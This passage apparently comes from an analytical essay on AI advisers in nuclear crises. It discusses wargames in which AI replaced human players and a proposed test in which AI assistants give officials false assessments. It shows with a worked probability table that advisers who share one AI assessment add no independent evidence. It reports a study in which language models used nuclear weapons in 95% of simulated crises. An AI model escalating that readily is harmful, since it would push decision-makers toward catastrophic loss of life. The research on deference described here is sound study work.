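In other games, the AI has replaced a human player. Language models replaced human experts in a US–China crisis in *Human vs. Machine* (2024), and an AI played Russia against a NATO team in the National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026). AI Frontiers cites a 2026 King's College London study in which language models used nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. A model that escalates this readily could be a dangerous adviser, which makes the question of deference more pressing, but the result does not show how a person would respond to its advice.

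*Snow Globe* (2025) describes a wargame system that can give human players customised AI assistants, which could be used for a better test. An organiser could have an assistant give some officials a false assessment, have a human analyst give others the same assessment, and compare both groups with officials who received neither.

### When several advisers rely on one assessment

A leader could be misled by software without deferring to it. Suppose that, in a serious crisis, the chance that an attack is under way is 1 in 100 before any warning arrives. Three advisers each tell the president that an attack is under way. Each is nine times as likely to say this if it is true as if it is false.

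| How the advisers reached their view | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|
| One adviser only | 8% |
| Three advisers, each using separate evidence | 88% |
| Three advisers, all accepting the same AI assessment | 8% |

In the last two cases, the president hears the same three statements from the same three people. A president who needed to be 61% sure before launching, like the typical participant in Tao's experiment, would be sure enough in both cases, but the evidence would justify that confidence only in the second. In the first of the two, the extra two opinions add nothing, even though the president has consulted widely and has not followed a machine.

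Real advisers would fall somewhere between those extremes, because each would have some knowledge that the software lacked, perhaps that the other side's leader was travelling abroad. The example also assumes that nobody mentions the common source. If the president had time to ask each adviser what sensor data they had seen for themselves, and the advisers knew where their briefing papers came from, the president would learn that they had no separate evidence.
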